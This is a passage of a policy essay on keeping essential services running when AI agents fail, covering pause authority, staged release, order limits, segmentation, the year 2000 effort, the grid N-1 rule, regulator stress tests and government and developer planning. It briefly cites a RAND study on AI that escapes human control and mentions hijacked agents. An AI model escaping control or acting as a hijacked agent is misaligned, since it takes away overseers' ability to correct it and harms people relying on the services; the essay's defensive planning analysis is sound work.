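The cheapest rehearsal is a discussion around a table, which shows whether people know whom to call but not whether a planner can still order for two and a half shops before the dairies close. To test that, the distributor could switch off the agents for 25 shops one Tuesday, then for 100, and compare the waste and empty shelves with those at other shops. A live test may also reveal that the planners' passwords work only while the agents' software is running.

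The plan must also name who may stop the agents. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system in the meantime. The distributor could let any night supervisor pause all orders for two hours without asking permission, since a short pause delays orders but loses few sales. Only a senior manager could extend the pause, because a longer one means that some shops get no food. The firm should not punish a supervisor who pauses orders unnecessarily, or the next supervisor will wait until they are certain something is wrong.

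Restoration needs its own sequence of steps. Staff first correct or set aside the records that the fault has spoiled, so that nobody copies last week's milk orders. The lorries then go to the emptiest shops. The agents can return in stages. At first they only propose orders for 50 shops, and planners compare these with their own. Restarting everything at once could overload suppliers with orders, much as AWS's servers overloaded the system that was trying to reconnect them.

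### Technical measures and where they fail

Several technical measures can make a failure smaller or give people more time. Each works against some faults and not others.

Staged release means giving an update to a few users first. If the distributor tries a new model in ten shops for three days, a fault that affects every shop will show up before the update reaches the other 990. But the trial has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one shop in 100, and even a trial in 100 shops would miss it more than a third of the time. Staged release is also poor at finding faults that appear only under special conditions, such as the defect in Microsoft's gateway fix that stayed hidden for over three months. Other faults appear only at full scale. For example, 1,000 shops buying too many strawberries might change the price, though ten would not.

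Automatic limits block actions that are too large or unusual. A rule that no order may exceed twice the normal amount would have stopped the tenfold milk order without anyone having to understand the error. The same rule would leave shops short of bottled water before a storm, when shoppers want three times as much as usual, so a person must be able to lift the limit. A limit on each order also won't catch small errors that add up. If the agents order 3% too much of everything, every order will pass, and only a limit on the total will catch the excess.

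Some actions are easy to reverse for a while. The distributor can hold each order for an hour before sending it, and cancel the whole batch if something looks wrong. An hour would be enough for an automatic check, but not for the planner who noticed the milk at hour 20. Holding orders for a day would help more but make fresh food a day older. Once the lorry leaves the dairy, the firm can only compensate for the mistake.

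The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends dividing systems into segments so that a faulty or hijacked agent can damage only one of them. If the distributor split its shops into five regions with separate records and permissions, a corrupted file in one region would not affect the other 800 shops. The regions would also need to install updates on different days, because the divisions would not limit the damage if all five received the same faulty model on the same night.

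A second supplier helps when the first has an outage or goes bankrupt, but models from different companies can share flaws. The firm also has to keep the second system connected, since a contract alone does not provide a working fallback. Shelby recommends building software so that one model can replace another without changes to everything around it. This reduces performance somewhat, because the firm has to avoid features that only one supplier offers.

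Manual operation is the only one of these measures that still works if every available model fails, but it is also the slowest and reaches only a tenth of the distributor's shops. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* argues that AI trained on ordinary variation struggles in a cascading crisis, and proposes limiting its independence and matching the type of human oversight to each sector. For the distributor, this could mean letting the agents order freely in a normal week but requiring approval for large changes when several suppliers fail at once. Planners would then have the most orders to approve when they were already busiest.

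### The year 2000 problem

The largest planning effort of this kind took place in the late 1990s. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid card. Firms and governments listed their systems, ranked them, repaired and tested the important ones, and wrote fallback plans for the rest. Common estimates put the cost at $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. In April 1999, North American electricity companies held a joint drill, running their systems without some of their normal voice and data links.

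Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. An American ground station temporarily could not process images from spy satellites, and a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Banks, power and telephones kept working almost everywhere.

People have argued ever since about whether the work prevented a disaster. The economist John Quiggin and other sceptics note that countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems. They conclude that repairing many systems after they failed would have been cheaper. Defenders reply that the places that did little used fewer old computers and benefited from repairs that large software companies had made for everybody. The fault was real, since engineers found programs that failed when they set the date forward.

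Both sides are probably right about some of the spending. Repairing the systems that ran payments and power was cheap compared with a week without them. Checking every office computer was often a waste, since staff could have fixed any that failed in January with little harm. This supports ranking services before spending money on them. It also explains why a firm's directors may regret paying for a fallback that worked, because they cannot easily tell whether there would have been a disaster without it.

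The year 2000 fault is only partly comparable to an AI failure. People knew what the fault was and the exact day it would arrive, so they could easily agree on a deadline. The nature and timing of an AI failure are not known in advance, so a distributor cannot know when its planners must be ready or when it can safely let them go.

### The power-grid rule

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a power system to survive the sudden loss of any one important component. Suppose three power lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If the city uses 240, each line carries 80 and nothing seems wrong. But if one line fails, the other two have to carry 120 each, so they overload and disconnect, and the city loses power. The rule therefore limits the load to 200 megawatts, although the three lines together could carry 300.

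After a line fails, the two remaining lines are at their limit and could not withstand another failure. The operator then has to make the system safe again, usually within 30 minutes, for example by starting a local power station.

On 14 August 2003, software that should have raised alarms in an Ohio control room stopped working without anyone noticing. A major line failed at 3:05 p.m., and the system survived, as the rule required. But the operators did not know the line was out, so they did not return the system to a safe state. Two more lines failed by 3:41, and soon after 4 p.m. a cascade cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The violations found by the joint investigation included the failure to restore a safe state within 30 minutes. Congress made the reliability standards mandatory two years later.

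In September 2011, the loss of one line in Arizona led to a blackout for about 2.7 million customers within 11 minutes. Investigators again found that operators had not kept the system in a state where it could survive such a loss. Grids routinely lose single components without a blackout, so these cases are good evidence that the rule works when operators follow it.

The rule assumes that components fail one at a time. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line, and two large power stations and many small generators disconnected almost together. The grid operator had 1,000 megawatts in reserve, enough for the largest single loss it expected, but the combined loss was more than 1,800 megawatts. Automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to keep power on for the rest, and reconnected customers all had power again within 45 minutes. Some trains could not restart until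 a technician reached them, so passengers were still delayed long after power was restored.

A similar rule for AI could require essential industries to survive the loss of any one model, supplier or data centre. Each of the five payment firms would need enough spare capacity to help cover the failure of one of the others, but that capacity would not help if all five ran on the same model and it failed. Before applying the rule, a regulator would need to know which firms share a supplier so that it could decide what counts as one component.

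Power grid operators can calculate whether a grid would survive the loss of a line, because physics determines where the power will flow. No comparable calculation exists for what 20 distributors' AI agents will do when one of their suppliers disappears, so the distributors would have to find out through simulations and live tests.

### Acting before AI is built in

The grid had the rule before most of its current customers connected to it, whereas AI is entering infrastructure now. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on 3 December, that the United States should adopt protective measures immediately, because reversing course later will be difficult and prohibitively expensive.

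They give several reasons. AI is becoming essential to managing energy, transport and communications, while also depending on them. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or go back. The current rush of investment is also an opportunity, because companies can add protection while they build data centres and connect AI to their equipment. They cite the example of utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The study applies established practices for reducing the risks of new technology to AI in infrastructure, and addresses its agenda to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations.

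Bob Kolasky used to run the US government's National Risk Management Center and now works for a company that sells risk management tools. In HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, he proposes first identifying the companies AI depends on, including makers of chips and electrical equipment that nobody used to regard as critical infrastructure. He wants local police and emergency services to know where the important sites are, and disaster plans to keep those sites supplied. He also calls for secure software, mandatory monitoring, and stress tests that show whether the failure of one component would spread.

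These measures mainly protect AI from failures in the infrastructure around it. This is useful because the distributor's agents stop if their data centre loses power, but none of the measures would keep food moving if the agents themselves went wrong. To keep it moving, infrastructure operators also need staffed fallbacks and limits on what AI can do.

The argument about timing is convincing for measures that affect the system's design. Giving five regions separate records costs little when the firm first installs its agents, but separating them after hundreds of programs rely on a single database costs a great deal. The argument is weaker for staff. If the distributor waited five years and then hired 60 planners, training them for six months at full pay would be a one-time cost of about $1.8 million. The distributor could afford that, provided somebody can still teach them and 19 other firms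 are not looking for planners too.

The internet example also partly supports the other side. Utilities connected their systems with poor security, later repaired many of the weaknesses at considerable expense, and mostly maintained service. Anyone writing detailed rules in 1995 would have had to guess which connections would matter. Anyone writing them for AI in 2026 has the same problem, so the safest early measures are useful whichever systems become essential, such as listing what depends on AI and testing fallbacks.

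ARI (2026), an American AI policy group, wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, arguing that existing arrangements do not manage sector-wide risks. The designation would bring companies and agencies together to share information, but it would not by itself give anyone a fallback. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) makes 18 recommendations after four discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. The coalition wants American AI security policy to make keeping physical services running a central aim, but its main concern is attackers who use AI against industrial equipment.

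### Exercises by financial authorities

Financial authorities can test what would happen if several banks failed on the same day, which a single bank cannot find out by testing itself. In 2022 the Bank of England tested how firms would respond to an incident that corrupted payment data, much like an AI system that keeps running but gives wrong results. In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack that had damaged the databases of their main systems. It required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery and provide evidence that it had worked. It found that banks generally had plans but that many needed to improve them.

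Neither test involved the loss of an AI model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged British regulators to run stress tests designed for AI. Shelby adds that only the authorities can see how many firms share a supplier.

In a useful test, a regulator might tell every bank that a particular model will be unavailable for 30 days and ask how many payments each could process on days 1, 3 and 30. If ten banks each planned to switch to the same second supplier, each plan would be sensible on its own, but the regulator could ask the supplier whether it has enough computers to serve all ten. In a second version, the regulator could leave the model running but make one answer in 50 wrong, without telling the banks when the errors start, and measure how long each bank takes to notice.

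Such a test can also make banks seem better prepared than they are. Banks know when it is coming and can assign their best people to it, and regulators tend to choose scenarios they expect most banks to survive.

### Government emergency plans

China has gone furthest in writing AI into its emergency planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, which recommends that Australia do the same. National guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the guide for generative AI services appeared in draft in December 2024 and was officially released in September 2025. These documents settle in advance how officials should classify an incident, which saves time when one occurs. But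 Shelby's standard for firms also applies to governments, and a list of phases does not show that they have the staff to carry them out.

The United States has some exercises and a stated aim. Its AI Action Plan calls for "prudent planning" so that a failure of AI systems does little damage to critical services, and for existing emergency procedures to cover AI incidents. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Future Society, a policy organisation, argues that reporting an incident is different from responding to one, and that no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the government needs to build its ability to spot new risks, respond to incidents and adapt policy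 quickly.

Guidance for infrastructure operators has existed for longer. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* describes a framework that the Department of Homeland Security published in November 2024. The framework applies to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors and covers failures in the design and use of AI as well as attacks. American and allied agencies added joint guidance in December 2025.

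The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also run discussion exercises on AI incidents. The second tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The exercises focused on security incidents and on how companies and the government would share information. A power company that took part would know whom to call if its AI system failed, but it would still need its own way to run the grid while the system was down.

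RAND runs exercises in which participants act as the president's senior national security advisers during a crisis caused by advanced AI. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that failures of advanced models could disrupt many essential services at once. They focus on AI that escapes human control, but much of the preparation would also help in an accident. In either case, if hospitals and water companies lost the same model at the same time, officials would have to decide who got the few available engineers first.

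### What the AI developers are preparing for

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately planning for what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that shut down access to financial services or the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

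The planning Curi describes is mostly political, and focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives expect a public revolt against AI and its leaders. They see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. One proposal, a compulsory off switch for advanced AI, has support from both parties and some of the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

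OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well have separate plans for restoring their services, which an article about politics would not necessarily mention. The forecasts come from unnamed insiders and mostly concern attacks, so they provide little evidence about how likely an accidental failure is.

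For a distributor, the most useful parts of a developer's plan would be how long the previous version of the model will stay available, how quickly the developer can restore it, and which customers get priority when there are too few computers for everyone. Hospitals and grid operators would presumably want priority over a grocery firm. If the developer sets that order before a failure, a distributor near the end of the queue can find out while it still has time to hire planners.
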